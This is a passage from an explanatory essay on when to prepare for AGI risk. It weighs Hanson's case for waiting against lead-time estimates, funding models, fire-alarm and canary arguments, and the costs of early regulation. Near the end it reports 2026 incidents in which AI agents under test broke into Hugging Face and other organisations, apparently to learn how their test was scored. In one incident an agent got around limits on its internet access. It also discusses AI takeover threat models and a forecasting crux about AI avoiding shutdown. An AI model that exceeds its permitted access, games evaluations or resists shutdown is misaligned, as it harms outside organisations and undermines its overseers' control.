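Hanson described almost exactly this case in his interview with AI Impacts. If the average wait for AGI is 200 years and the chance is the same every year, the chance for next year is one in 200, or 0.5%. He agreed that people in that position would have to start work ahead of time, since they could never be sure how long they had.

Even so, 0.5% is the wrong figure to look at. If AGI almost certainly won't arrive next year, then nobody needs to be ready next year, but a ten-year programme that begins today will protect nobody until 2036. The chance that AGI arrives within a lead time of T years is

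1 − (1 − 1/200)^T,

which is about 4.9% for ten years.

If the programme achieves nothing until it is complete, starting today can't remove that 4.9% chance, but it can keep the chance from growing. A government that waits ten years to start will be unprotected for twenty years, with a 9.5% chance that AGI arrives in that time.

Hanson chose 200 years only as an illustration. A constant yearly chance of about 2.1% would match the expert panel's estimate of a roughly 40% chance of AGI by 2050.

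| Lead time | Chance of AGI within it, if the average wait is 200 years | Chance of AGI within it, if there is a 40% chance by 2050 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 0.5% | 2.1% |
| 5 years | 2.5% | 10% |
| 10 years | 4.9% | 19% |
| 20 years | 9.5% | 35% |

These are chances of AGI, so p would be smaller.

Hanson doesn't believe the yearly chance is constant. He argued that if AI advances by many small steps, progress expected to take 200 years will take perhaps 10% more or less. AGI would then arrive in 180 to 220 years, with almost no chance of arriving in the next ten, and a ten-year preparation programme could safely begin 170 years from now. He added that experienced researchers have some idea how far they have come. If they are only halfway after many decades, they are much less likely to finish in the next five years than a constant yearly chance suggests.

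Steady progress in AI would be reassuring only if the expected wait for AGI were much longer than the time needed to prepare. Suppose the expected wait were twenty years, again give or take 10%, so that AGI would arrive in 18 to 22 years. A ten-year programme would have to begin within eight years to be sure of finishing in time, and a twenty-year programme should have begun two years ago.

Hanson told AI Impacts that people should build a field of research just before they need it, and that starting is "crazy" if they are wrong about the timing by a factor of ten or a thousand. Russell could accept that principle. If a field takes twenty years to build, people preparing for nuclear war in the year 1000, as Hanson imagined, would have started nearly fifty times too early. Someone who expects AGI in a century would be starting five times too early today, while someone who expects it in 2050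 has 24 years left, only four more than the field would need.

### Two measured lead times

The European Commission proposed the European Union's AI Act in April 2021. The Commission gained powers to enforce the Act's rules on general-purpose models, the kind behind chatbots, in August 2026, five years and four months later. Lawmakers have postponed many of the duties on high-risk uses, such as software that screens job applicants, until December 2027, six years and eight months after the proposal. The Union already had a parliament, courts and national regulators, and it didn't need the consent of the United States or China. A treaty that needed their consent could easily take longer. A law proposed today that took as long as the high-risk duties would take effect in mid-2033, some months after the median date Metaculus forecasters gave for AGI.

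The Act also shows the trouble with starting early. The original proposal contained no rules for general-purpose models, because few lawmakers were thinking about them in 2021, and negotiators had to add some later. Hanson could cite this as evidence that people legislate badly for systems they haven't seen. But the negotiators added those rules to an existing bill, and would probably have taken longer starting from nothing.

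Technical methods can take years too. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare a system's outputs and the system learns to produce the kind they prefer. Researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind published an influential version in 2017, which they tested on simulated robots and Atari games. It reached the general public about five and a half years later, when ChatGPT was released in November 2022. For part of that time, language models weren't good enough to be worth training this way, so the delay doesn't show how fast researchers could have moved in an emergency. Both examples are also successes, and we can't measure the lead time of a treaty or method that never works.

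### What to do first

Some preparations can start later than others. *Allocating risk mitigation across time* (Cotton-Barratt, 2015) discusses Toby Ord's argument that early work on a distant danger should mainly involve choosing a direction and attracting people, with most of the detailed research left until later. Research on a flaw in one design is wasted if AGI turns out to have a different design, but people trained as researchers can change direction. Some detailed research still has to come early, because some later results depend on it and recruits need something to work on.

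Cotton-Barratt adds a reason to do more of the detailed work now. Only people working now can prepare for AGI that arrives soon, while many others will have the chance to prepare for AGI that arrives late. If AGI arrives soon, less work will have gone into preparing for it, so each extra year of work will matter more.

He compares AGI within twenty years with AGI twenty to seventy years away, counting from 2015. He assumes that the chance of solving the safety problem rises with the logarithm of the total work done on it. Each doubling of the total then adds the same amount to the chance of success, so an extra year of work is worth ten times as much when it joins 100 years of work as when it joins 1,000. The value of working on early arrival, compared with late arrival, is the product of three ratios:

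- how likely early arrival is, compared with late arrival
- how useful today's work would be if AGI came early, compared with late
- how much work the late problem will receive in total, compared with the early one

Researchers at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute supplied estimates of three factors, with medians of 0.22, 1.5 and 10. Their product, 3.3, suggests that extra work on early arrival was about three times as valuable as extra work on later arrival, although early arrival seemed less than a quarter as likely.

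This calculation leaves out Ord's point that work done now attracts more work later. In a second model, Cotton-Barratt assumes that any boost to a field today keeps it proportionally larger permanently. The comparison then depends on how much work each problem has received so far, rather than on how many people will work on it later. The median answer was that the late problem had received three times as much, so the result is 0.22 × 3, or 0.66, which slightly favours late arrival.

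Cotton-Barratt expects the truth to lie between the two models and doesn't take either number literally. His caution is wise, because there were only five to eight estimates of each ratio, and the first model gives about 0.12 with the lowest estimates and about 150 with the highest. The 2015 estimates of the dates are also out of date. If early arrival, by 2035, now seems as likely as arrival in the following fifty years, the same calculations give 15 and 3, and both favour preparing for early arrival.

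He also suspects that people avoid this work for fear of looking silly. If AGI has a 1% chance of arriving soon, a person who spends twenty years preparing for it has a 99% chance of seeming to have wasted that time.

Cook and Corlouer (2022), in *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work*, tried to calculate how fast donors should spend. They imagined a single funder controlling all the money set aside for AI risk by effective altruists, who try to do as much good as possible with their donations. They estimated this at about $4 billion. Each year the funder can spend on research, spend on influencing how companies develop AI, or save.

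Savings grow by 20% a year at first and later by 8.5%. Spending has diminishing returns, so doubling a year's research budget produces only about 23% more research. About 3% of research goes out of date each year, while influence loses half its value in less than three years and becomes more expensive as other groups compete for it. The funder also discounts later success by 2% a year, because some other disaster might come first. The chance that AGI goes well follows an S-shaped curve, so the first efforts achieve little, the next achieve a lot, and the last achieve little.

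In most versions of the model, the funder should spend between 5% and 35% of its capital each year in the 2020s. Actual spending at the time was at most 3% a year. The highest rate applies if AGI has a median date of 2030 and is hard to make safe. With a median date of 2040 and medium difficulty, the best rate is about 12%. With a median date of 2050 and a hard problem, it falls to roughly 5%.

The model includes Hanson's point that saved money grows, and assumes much higher growth rates than most investors could hope for, but spending faster still gives better results. The benefit varies a good deal, however. Compared with spending a constant 4% a year, the best schedule improves the model's measure of success by 39% in one case where the median date for AGI is 2030, but by less than 2% if AGI is hard to make safe and the median date is 2050.

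Cook and Corlouer also considered a "fire alarm" that gives the funder short notice of when AGI will arrive. A funder who could spend a tenth of its money in the last six months did 36% better than one with no alarm, and one who could spend a fifth in the last year did 56% better. In their model, having the alarm also made it best to spend more before it sounded, rather than save more for afterwards.

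The model leaves out safety research that other people would do anyway, which Cook and Corlouer regard as probably its biggest weakness. Cook estimated its adjustable numbers, of which there are about 40, and reported thinking about each for at least five minutes and "sometimes no more". Donors who save for a later emergency can also lose the money before they need it. More than half of the wealth Cook and Corlouer counted in the whole movement belonged to Sam Bankman-Fried, whose cryptocurrency exchange, FTX, collapsed the following month.

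### Can money replace time?

Hanson's advice to save assumes that a large sum spent late can achieve as much as a small sum spent early. He defended this in 2019 in the comments on *Some disjunctive reasons for urgency on AI risk*, a post by computer engineer Wei Dai. Dai listed reasons to work urgently on alignment (making AI systems pursue the goals people intend) that apply even if no single AI suddenly takes over the world. For example, aligned systems may cost more to design and run, so if the first human-level systems are not aligned, aligned ones may never catch up.

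Hanson replied that solving problems is "mostly a matter of total resources devoted, not time devoted". He accepted that some problems take a certain amount of time regardless of the resources devoted to them, but he did not think this was one of them.

Several participants disagreed. One pointed out that a thousandfold increase in resources had not made science a thousand times faster, perhaps because the easy discoveries came first, a few exceptional people do most of the important work, or large fields are hard to coordinate. Another added that newcomers to a specialised field need more years of training before they can begin. In another comment, a participant compared alignment to general relativity, arguing that fifty mediocre physicists could not have replaced Einstein and that even fifty Einsteins would not have finished the theory fifty times sooner.

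Under a rule of thumb from software development, offered in the same discussion, output is proportional to time multiplied by the logarithm of the number of programmers. Ten people working for thirty years would then achieve as much as 1,000 people working for ten years or a million working for five. Finishing in one year would take 10^30 people.

The rule doesn't hold if small teams can work separately and any of them might find the answer. One participant viewed public-key encryption as this kind of problem. If each team has a 1% chance of success per year, a hundred teams have a 63% chance that at least one succeeds within a year. A single team would need a century for the same chance. If alignment is like that, Hanson is largely right, provided that a hundred competent teams exist when the funding becomes available.

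Dai doubted that resources saved now would buy more alignment work later. People in the field complained of a shortage of talent more often than a shortage of money, and leaving a researcher idle today doesn't produce more researchers later. A funder who saves for the emergency will have to compete with every other funder for the same few people. Hanson answered that if nothing could be moved, there was nothing to discuss. Dai replied that money and talent could move to other good causes today, but that holding them back for later alignment work made little sense.

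Dai also thought that the safest methods might depend on hard philosophical problems, which could take a century to solve even if work began immediately, so starting after a ten-year warning would be far too late. Hanson doubted that philosophy would help much and still preferred to wait for concrete systems. Dai's argument is strongest if AGI is a long way off. If AGI arrives in 2050, work that takes a century will be too late whether it begins now or in 2040, and people will need a method that doesn't depend on solving those problems.

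Dai and Hanson also disagreed about how soon advanced AI would arrive. Dai quoted Paul Christiano's estimate that human labour had about a 15% chance of becoming obsolete within ten years and about a 35% chance within twenty. Hanson called these "crazy extreme predictions" and said he would happily bet against them. If advanced AI is a century or more away, as he expected, it matters little whether training a researcher takes five years or ten.

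### When AI does the research

AI systems that can do research could make Hanson's late surge much more practical. A developer could run as many copies of such a system as its computers allowed, without years of recruitment and training. In Cotton-Barratt's first model, these copies would greatly increase the total work on the problem and reduce the value of an extra year of human work done now, at least if their help arrives in time and people can trust it.

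MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, consider the argument that we should work only on alignment now and leave other problems to superintelligent AI, because a badly misaligned system will take over whatever else we prepare, while an aligned one can solve the remaining problems. They accept this reasoning in some cases. For instance, if AI will soon speed up drug discovery dramatically, paying more people to search for new drugs by hand has limited value. They would also leave most work on nanotechnology until later, though they want a few people to become experts in it.

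They reject the argument as a general rule because AI would not speed everything up equally. They think AI able to replace human researchers would probably produce a century's worth of technological progress in less than a decade. People would still need time to think, and institutions would still have to keep to their timetables. In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration's advisers met to consider the Pfizer-BioNTech Covid vaccine almost a month after the main trial results, possibly because the agency must announce such meetings at least 15 days ahead. If technology advanced ten times as fast as it does now, a law that took six years and eight months to come into effect would do so after 67 years' worth of change at today's pace.

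MacAskill and Moorhouse illustrate the problem with the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, which would have lasted 31 hours if events had moved ten times faster. Robert F. Kennedy, who took part in the negotiations, later wrote that if the Americans had had to decide within twenty-four hours, they would have taken a much riskier course.

Some dangers could also arrive before any AI can help with them. A group of people might use moderately capable AI to seize control of a country or an AI company. Better systems would come too late to undo this, since the same group would control them. MacAskill and Moorhouse think this danger would probably come before that of a takeover by AI itself, because it would be easier for AI systems to take over with the help of people who already had some power.

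Other opportunities may disappear before superintelligent AI arrives. Governments are setting norms for autonomous weapons now, and these could affect how large their drone armies become. The last major treaty on outer space has lasted almost unchanged for nearly 60 years, so the next one may still apply long after AGI arrives. Politicians and chief executives usually hold their posts for years, so those in office when AGI arrives may have taken their posts well before then. Machine learning researchers can influence AI companies by refusing to work for some of them, but they will lose most of that influence once AI can do their jobs.

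An agreement to share power may be possible only while nobody knows who will reach superintelligence first. The United States and China could each promise that, if it gets there first, it will respect the other's sovereignty and share the benefits. MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that both should prefer a guaranteed 20% of the world's resources to a 20% chance of having them all. Once one country has won, it has no reason to make such an offer. It may also have no reason to keep an earlier promise, so the governments would need a way to enforce the agreement, and preparation would have to start earlier to allow time for that.

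Early work can also make AI useful for preparation sooner. In 2025, MacAskill and Moorhouse noted that American and British civil servants working on sensitive matters could not easily use the best AI models available to the public. Governments could change their purchasing and security rules and begin training staff. These changes would be useful even if AGI never came, unlike a treaty on sharing the world after superintelligence.

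## Will convincing evidence appear in time?

Waiting for a warning before preparing succeeds only if a sign of danger appears early enough, the people who must act believe it, and their response works. The probability of a timely warning, q, is the product of these three chances, each estimated assuming the earlier steps went well. If each chance is 90%, q is about 73%. In the worked case, waiting was the better choice only if q was above about 97%, which would require chances of about 99% each.

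### The fire alarm argument

In 2017 Eliezer Yudkowsky argued that there is no fire alarm for AGI and never will be. He began with an experiment that the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley published in 1968, in which smoke entered a room where students were filling in a questionnaire. Of the students who were alone, 75% reported the smoke, compared with 10% of those sitting with two actors who pretended not to care. The psychologists also tested eight groups of three ordinary students. In five of the groups nobody reported the smoke, even when it was thick enough to make them cough. If each student had been as likely to report it as a student alone, somebody would have done so in 98% of groups (1 − 0.25³), rather than in three of the eight.

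Yudkowsky attributes this to a fear of looking panicky. Each student tries to look calm while checking how the others are reacting, and sees only people who look calm. A fire alarm lets people leave without looking foolish, because everyone knows that everyone else has heard it. This works even though an alarm is weaker evidence of fire than smoke is, since most alarms are false.

He thinks that many people who want more evidence about AGI are really waiting for this kind of permission, and mistake their fear of embarrassment for uncertainty. To check, he suggests imagining that everyone on Earth agreed that AGI had a 50% chance of arriving within some number of years, and agreed on what people should do at that point. Someone who would then act without hesitation was not being held back by doubt about the date.

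He thinks permission will not come partly because of historical precedent. In 1901 Wilbur Wright told his brother that powered flight was fifty years away, and they flew in 1903. Enrico Fermi called a chain reaction a remote possibility in early 1939 and ran one himself in December 1942. Other scientists knew less than these men and were even less likely to foresee these breakthroughs. An invention arrives when the best-informed team in the world is ready, so we can learn little about the date from an average researcher's difficulties.

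AI research also won't start to feel easy as AGI approaches, because companies pay researchers to do whatever is still hard. When Yudkowsky asked how long it took before one graduate student could reproduce the whole field's best work in a week, the most common answer was five years.

A correct forecast can also stay the same until the event happens. Someone who rolls a twenty-sided die until it shows a 1 should always expect to need twenty more rolls, even just before the roll that succeeds. If AGI depends on breakthroughs that arrive like this, good forecasters will give no more notice than bad ones.

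Yudkowsky expects signs that AGI is near, but he thinks people will always be able to dispute them. When IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion in 1997, researchers mostly learned that a computer could win at chess without much general intelligence. The first impressive feats will usually be ones that were easier than people had thought, so playing them down is often reasonable. He took the 2016 victory of DeepMind's AlphaGo at the board game Go more seriously because its methods were more general, but admitted that neither he nor anyone else could show that it meant AGI would arrive within ten years.

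The historical examples are weaker evidence than they seem because they all concern inventions that arrived. People also said that flight was decades away when it really was. Yudkowsky accepts this, and claims only that the forecast feels the same to the forecaster whether the invention is near or distant. If he is right, that is a good reason to distrust confident statements that AGI is distant, but it isn't evidence that AGI is near.

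### Do people need an alarm?

Grace (2021), who has surveyed AI researchers about their field's future, agrees with about half of Yudkowsky's essay but doubts that fire alarms work as he describes, even for fires. In a filmed repeat of the smoke experiment with an alarm added, the people sitting with actors still stayed where they were. In another film, people who heard an alarm waited for somebody to tell them what to do. She suspects that people who do leave often do so because an institution requires it or they cannot bear the noise. Alarms also wake sleeping people. They give a cautious person something to point to besides their own judgement, which can help a little without convincing everyone at once.

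Grace also looked for alarms in the history of other dangers and found few. A few scientists worried that chemicals called CFCs were destroying the ozone layer. In 1976 the US National Academy of Sciences reported that the evidence strongly supported their concern, and several countries then banned some uses of CFCs. Concern about recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms, spread from a few biologists to an international conference, while other scientists objected throughout. The bombing of Hiroshima was perhaps the least ambiguous signal on her list, but Japan had not surrendered when the United States bombed Nagasaki three days later.

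She thinks embarrassment delays people's response but doesn't prevent it. As evidence accumulates, a few people risk ridicule, which makes it easier for others to agree. She therefore rejects the idea that people must either act before they are convinced or wait until they die. She thinks they should read the available signs and correct for the pressure to seem relaxed. A reader's summary accompanying *Beyond fire alarms* counts 16 ideas in her essay for reducing that pressure.

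Later research on bystanders partly supports her. *Bystanders and the Murder of George Floyd* describes a review of many experiments, which found that in violent or dangerous emergencies people are no less likely to help when others are present, and can be more likely. In camera footage from the Netherlands, South Africa and the United Kingdom, at least one bystander intervened in nine out of ten public conflicts. A fight is easy to recognise, whereas the students who stayed put in the smoke experiment said they had thought what they saw probably wasn't smoke. Most evidence about AGI has been similarly ambiguous, so the experiment remains relevant until much clearer evidence appears.

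The gradual process Grace describes may still be too slow, and she admits that it isn't obviously up to the challenge. The process worked for CFCs, but it took 13 years. Scientists proposed in 1974 that CFCs were destroying ozone, and governments signed the main treaty against them, the Montreal Protocol, in 1987.

Her essay also points out, more hopefully, that people build fire alarms. They decide in advance how much smoke should set one off, when doing so doesn't look like panic. AGI has no such alarm partly because nobody has built one.

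### Canaries

The computer scientist Oren Etzioni, who then ran the Allen Institute for AI, proposed some signs in 2020. His article appeared in MIT Technology Review, as *New article from Oren Etzioni* notes. Miners used to take canaries underground because bad air would kill the birds before it killed people. Etzioni named four achievements that would serve the same purpose for human-level AI:

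- a system that works out for itself what it needs to learn and how to learn it
- cars that drive themselves as well as people do
- an AI doctor that can interview patients, consult colleagues and deal with complications
- an assistant, such as Amazon's Alexa, that can hold a substantive conversation on a rich topic

He excluded the full Turing test, in which a machine passes for a human in conversation, because he thought a system that passed it would already be human-level AI. He wrote that if AI reached one of his canary milestones, there would be "ample time" to design off-switches and decide what AI must not be allowed to do.

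*Response to Oren Etzioni's "How to know if artificial intelligence is about to destroy civilization"* (2020) accepts that these would be signs of AGI, but objects that they would therefore come too late. If AGI is close once AI can do a doctor's whole job, there is no reason to expect ample time after that. It compares Etzioni's plan to funding disease control only after an outbreak has begun. A commenter added that researchers also need to know which routes to AGI are likely to be safe, and that this knowledge is useful only long before AGI arrives. In Etzioni's favour, *New article from Oren Etzioni* suggests that companies could not deploy self-driving cars and AI doctors without first solving smaller versions of the safety problem. Those solutions might not work for AGI.

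Six years later, the canary that Etzioni listed last has died. He had told Alexa that his trophy would not fit into his carry-on because it was too large, and Alexa could not help. Today's chatbots handle such sentences easily and can discuss most subjects at length. Waymo carries passengers without a driver in several American cities, but only within chosen areas. AI systems read medical scans well but still do only part of a doctor's job. As for choosing what to learn, OpenAI announced an "automated research intern" in *Research acceleration* (2026) but added that "people still set our research priorities".

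The reaction to this death fits parts of both Yudkowsky's account and Grace's. Within a year of ChatGPT's release in November 2022, the heads of leading AI companies had signed a statement about the risk of extinction from AI, and the British government had held an international summit on AI safety. Other people concluded that conversation must be easier than they had thought, and people did not agree on how many years remained before AGI.

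Experts may also find it hard to name good canaries. Yudkowsky once asked a panel of prominent researchers, most of whom had just agreed that AGI was far off, to name the least impressive feat that they were very confident AI would not achieve within two years. After a silence, one named a robot that could unload a dishwasher without breaking anything. Another named a score of 80% or more on Winograd schemas, which are sentences like Etzioni's about the trophy. Yudkowsky took the silence to mean that the panelists had no model of progress to support their view that AGI was decades away.

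That may be unfair, since someone can know that a cathedral will take decades to build without knowing which parts will be unfinished in two years. The second forecast also seems to have been correct. According to a reply to the *Response*, GPT-2, a language model released in early 2019, raised the best score from 63% to 71%, while people score about 92%.

Cremer and Whittlestone (2021), in *Artificial Canaries*, propose a more systematic method, in which experts map how AI capabilities depend on one another. A capability that would make many others possible is a better warning sign than one that is merely impressive. Anyone who proposes such a sign should also estimate how many years of notice it gives, so that this can be compared with how long the response would take to prepare.

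### Lumpy progress

How much notice people get depends partly on whether progress comes in a few large jumps or many small steps. Robin Hanson thinks large jumps are rare. He told AI Impacts that the most-cited papers receive a fairly small share of a field's citations, and that the pattern is much the same in every field. If a few brilliant papers were responsible for most progress, they should receive most of the citations. The best locomotives available at each date since about 1800 also improved in many small steps, and the few larger gains in speed and efficiency make up little of the total. Big ideas usually need many small ones before they are useful, which smooths progress further.

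Hanson accepted that AlphaGo was a large single advance, but thought it no larger than others in seventy years of computing. Earlier AI booms had impressive demonstrations too.

Citations show how other researchers regard an idea, which is only loosely related to what a machine can do. Steady improvement in a system's parts can also make the whole system useful quite suddenly. Suppose a job has twenty steps, and a mistake in any of them ruins it. A system that gets each step right 90% of the time finishes the job 12% of the time. At 95% per step it finishes 36% of the time, and at 99% it finishes 82%. Customers would see a useless product become a good one even though its engineers had seen only gradual progress. Similarly, if AGI needs several abilities and developers achieve them at different times, then by the time the last one reaches human level, most of the others may be far beyond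 it.

Hanson's view also depends on his belief that intelligence consists of many specialised tools. He thinks humans overtook other apes through several modest changes in the brain that led to language and culture. Some people expect a jump because human brains evolved for hunting and gathering but can also do nuclear engineering, which suggests to them a single general ability that researchers might find all at once. Hanson said that evidence of important architectural differences between the brains of humans and other primates could change his mind.

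Recent measurements that combine many tests support Hanson. According to Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, the best score on its index of AI capability began rising about 90% faster in April 2024 and has since risen by a steady 14 or 15 points a year. Scores on single tests can rise much more abruptly. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar interactive puzzles, all of which people can solve. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) reports that the best AI score was about 0.5% in March 2026, 30% in July and 63% in September. Someone who had chosen that test as a canary would have had about six months between the first faint sign of progress and AI solving a majority of the puzzles.

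But smooth progress can still be too fast for institutions. On METR's measure of task length, GPT-4, released in March 2023, managed about three and a half minutes, and a model that METR tested in March 2026 managed at least 16 hours. The length rose more than 270-fold in three years, and no single jump accounted for most of the rise. If it kept doubling every four months, it would reach a full working month in about 14 months. The European Union's duties on high-risk AI will have taken six years and eight months to come into force, long enough for twenty doublings at that rate, or a millionfold increase. The trend may well end before then, but legislators would be far behind even if it slowed considerably.

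The same measure shows how a warning system can fail. The best systems reached the top of METR's scale just as they became able to do a day or two of work, so the scale became much less useful to people who were relying on it to decide when to act. METR can write longer tasks, but testing people and machines on month-long projects is slow and expensive.

### How much would evidence change people's minds?

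Even a clear measurement leads to action only if people agree on what it means. In 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 11 sceptics of AI risk, mostly superforecasters, and 11 AI experts who were concerned about it, and asked them to find evidence that might settle their disagreement. They spent eight weeks reading, forecasting and talking to one another. The institute published the results in 2024 as *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*.

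| Median estimate of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Sceptics | 0.1% | 0.12% |
| Concerned participants | 25% | 20% |

The participants also looked for "cruxes", questions whose answers would be known by 2030 and would change their estimates. One of the best was whether METR or a similar group would find that an AI system could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. The participants estimated how likely each answer was and how much it would change their estimates. From these replies, the institute calculated that learning the answer to one of the best cruxes would, on average, narrow the gap between the two sides by about one percentage point out of twenty.

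So the participants expected nearly all their disagreement to remain even after they saw the best evidence they could think of. They disagreed much less about the distant future. The sceptics gave a median probability of 30%, and the concerned participants 40%, to AI causing severe harm in the next thousand years, including extinction, large falls in population or widespread misery. Many sceptics evidently thought that AI could go very badly, but not this century.

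No evaluator is known to have found an AI with all the abilities described in the crux about self-copying and shutdown. The nearest case came in July 2026, when AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into another company's systems. METR investigated and published *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* in August. OpenAI had meant to keep about 1,200 agents separate, but they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 joined the attack. METR thought the agents were mainly trying to discover how the test was scored. A concerned participant could say that the agents showed most of what the crux describes. A sceptic could answer that they were pursuing a test score and had not shown that they could survive an attempt to shut them down.

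### The warnings of 2026

That intrusion and its aftermath are the best test so far of what happens after a warning. The attack on Hugging Face, which hosts AI models for other developers, took place between 11 and 13 July, and the company disclosed it on 16 July. On 20 July OpenAI found that its own agents were probably responsible and moved to contain them, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026). On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three organisations during badly configured tests. The tests dated back to April, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026).

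Hanson and LeCun had predicted failures of this kind, serious enough to notice and limited enough to learn from. But OpenAI took a week to discover that its agents were behind the attack, and the public heard about some of Anthropic's breaches roughly three months late. A much more harmful system might have done further damage during such delays.

The companies acted first. On 7 August OpenAI paused internal work on its unreleased model Astra wherever that work did not meet stricter controls. Axios reported on 18 August that OpenAI had also paused part of its latest models' training for two weeks. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) adds that the company delayed its largest planned training run until 28 August. Anthropic paused some of its riskier training for several weeks, as it explained in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

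On 3 September, seven weeks after Hugging Face's disclosure, OpenAI began releasing Astra, the first model it had placed in its "Critical" category for cyber risk. OpenAI restricted access to the most dangerous abilities but did not withhold the model.

Further incidents followed, including one on 20 September in which an agent got around limits on its internet access during training. *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026), by the Press Trust of India, reports that OpenAI then announced a wider pause, covering training and most other work in which its most capable models use tools. OpenAI said it would resume training only when it was confident in additional safeguards. It also shelved the public release of Astra's successor, planned for October, after that model failed to stay reliably within its authorised limits in internal tests.

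By then industry leaders were openly discussing a slowdown. On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which called for outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordination on the speed of development, and international cooperation. Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed and promised to accept evaluators too, and Elon Musk endorsed the essay. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta implied that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary.

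This is hard to reconcile with the idea that embarrassment is the main obstacle, since anyone who wanted to say that advanced AI was dangerous could quote the people building it. But Anthropic committed only to admitting the evaluators, which it could do without anyone else's consent. Coordinating on speed would require its rivals to slow down too, and Tan's model of two racing developers explains that difficulty better than the smoke experiment does.

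Governments moved more slowly and asked for less. By 14 September President Trump had dismissed calls for AI guardrails. On 25 September the United States announced a channel with China for discussing AI incidents. Four days later Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed a voluntary accord that provides for internal controls, an external auditor and a committee of each company's board (Associated Press, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, 2026). Nobody can enforce it in court. An official also confirmed that the Federal Trade Commission was investigating several AI companies. According to Axios, that inquiry had begun before OpenAI disclosed its part in the attack. On 4 October Trump chose Jay Clayton to lead a new "Super Intelligence Force".

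OpenAI announced its first pause in training about a month after Hugging Face's disclosure, and the American government took 75 days from the disclosure to obtain promises it cannot enforce. None of the government's steps obliged a company to stop training or releasing a model. Legislation normally takes far longer than 75 days, so stronger measures may still follow. The damage was also small compared with a catastrophe, and a worse incident might have produced a stronger response.

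Yudkowsky predicted in 2017 that institutions which ignore a danger will not suddenly become competent when the next sign of it appears. OpenAI's conduct only partly fits this prediction. Its controls failed again after it strengthened them, but its second pause was broader than its first and had no fixed end.

The events of 2026 give both sides a reason to feel vindicated, but they may not change q much. Suppose someone began the year thinking there was an 80% chance of an early sign, a 70% chance that those who must act would believe it, and a 50% chance that their response would then work. Their q was 28%. After the summer, they might raise the first figure to 95% because AI systems had failed in public without causing a catastrophe. They might also lower the last to 40% because the response had been mostly brief or voluntary. Their q would now be about 27%.

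## What does acting too early cost?

If q is only about 27%, acting now is worth about $240 billion more than waiting in the worked case, assuming the programme does no harm. If it did more than $240 billion of damage, waiting would be better. Research grants are unlikely to do that much damage, but a badly designed restriction on a technology used throughout the economy could.

### Rules that age badly

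David Collingridge argued in 1980 that anyone who tries to control a new technology faces a dilemma, which is now named after him. While the technology is young, it is easy to change, but nobody knows enough about its effects to say what needs changing. By the time the effects are plain, so many people depend on the technology that changing it is very hard. *Social Control of Technological Risks* explains that this knowledge comes late because a young technology keeps changing, and many of its effects appear only after people have built it into products and come to rely on them. Chesterman (2023) applies the dilemma to AI and thinks the real question is when to regulate rather than whether to do so.

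One rule in the European Union's AI Act looked dated before it even applied. In December 2023 negotiators agreed that regulators should presume a general-purpose model to pose "systemic risk", and place extra duties on its developer, if training it took more than 10^25 arithmetical operations. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, which roughly matched OpenAI's o1, then among the best reasoning models, on several tests of mathematics and programming. DeepSeek had built R1 on a model that uses 37 billion parameters (adjustable numbers) at a time, and had trained that model on 14.8 trillion tokens, or pieces of text. Training takes about six operations per parameter per token, so the total was about

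6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.3 × 10^24,

or a third of the threshold. The extra training in reasoning added comparatively little. The duties took effect in August 2025.

Lawmakers had left room for correction, since the European Commission can change the threshold or designate a model that falls below it. This resembles Collingridge's remedy. According to the encyclopedia article *Collingridge dilemma*, he recommended decentralised decisions and flexible designs rather than strict precaution, so that people could manage change by trial and error.

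A law's categories can be harder to correct than its numbers. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor warn that a law which labels all uses of AI in insurance "high-risk" may treat software that reads scanned forms like software that decides claims. But they also credit regulation with helping drones spread. The number of registered drones rose rapidly after the Federal Aviation Administration set clear rules for small drones in 2016.

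### Benefits lost to delay

In an open letter published by the non-profit Future of Life Institute in March 2023, Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell, Elon Musk and others asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than OpenAI's GPT-4 for at least six months. The leading laboratories carried on. In June 2026 Koh and Sanguanmoo wrote that the call seemed premature in hindsight, because more powerful systems had not caused significant harm and building them had taught people a great deal about AI's benefits and dangers. AI agents broke into Hugging Face a month later, but the damage was small enough that Koh and Sanguanmoo could still defend their judgement.

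The absence of serious harm is weak evidence, however, because a low-probability danger usually fails to occur. Price (2024) recalls in *Big bang, low bar* that NASA's managers aimed for a risk of catastrophic failure of one in 100,000 for each Space Shuttle launch. Engineers surveyed by the physicist Richard Feynman put the risk at about one in 100. The shuttle flew 24 times before Challenger exploded in January 1986. The chance of 24 safe flights was 79% if the engineers' figure was right and above 99.9% if the managers' figure was right. Someone who first thought the two figures equally likely should still have given the engineers' figure a 44% chance after those flights.

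Similarly, someone who thought in 2023 that continuing AI development without a pause carried a 1% risk of catastrophe within three years also thought there was a 99% chance of no catastrophe in that time. Those three years have now passed safely, which is almost no evidence that 1% was too high. It is much stronger evidence against the view that a catastrophe was likely.

Koh and Sanguanmoo's point about learning is stronger, because larger models were likely to teach people something whether or not they proved dangerous. A pause would also have delayed whatever good the models did. If all of AI's benefits arrive six months late, people lose about half a year of its eventual yearly benefit. If AI eventually adds 1% to American output, or about $310 billion a year, the delay costs $155 billion. With p at 0.1% and L at $3.4 quadrillion, as in the worked case, a pause is then worthwhile if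 it removes more than about 4.6% of the risk. The threshold rises to about 46% if AI eventually adds 10% to output.

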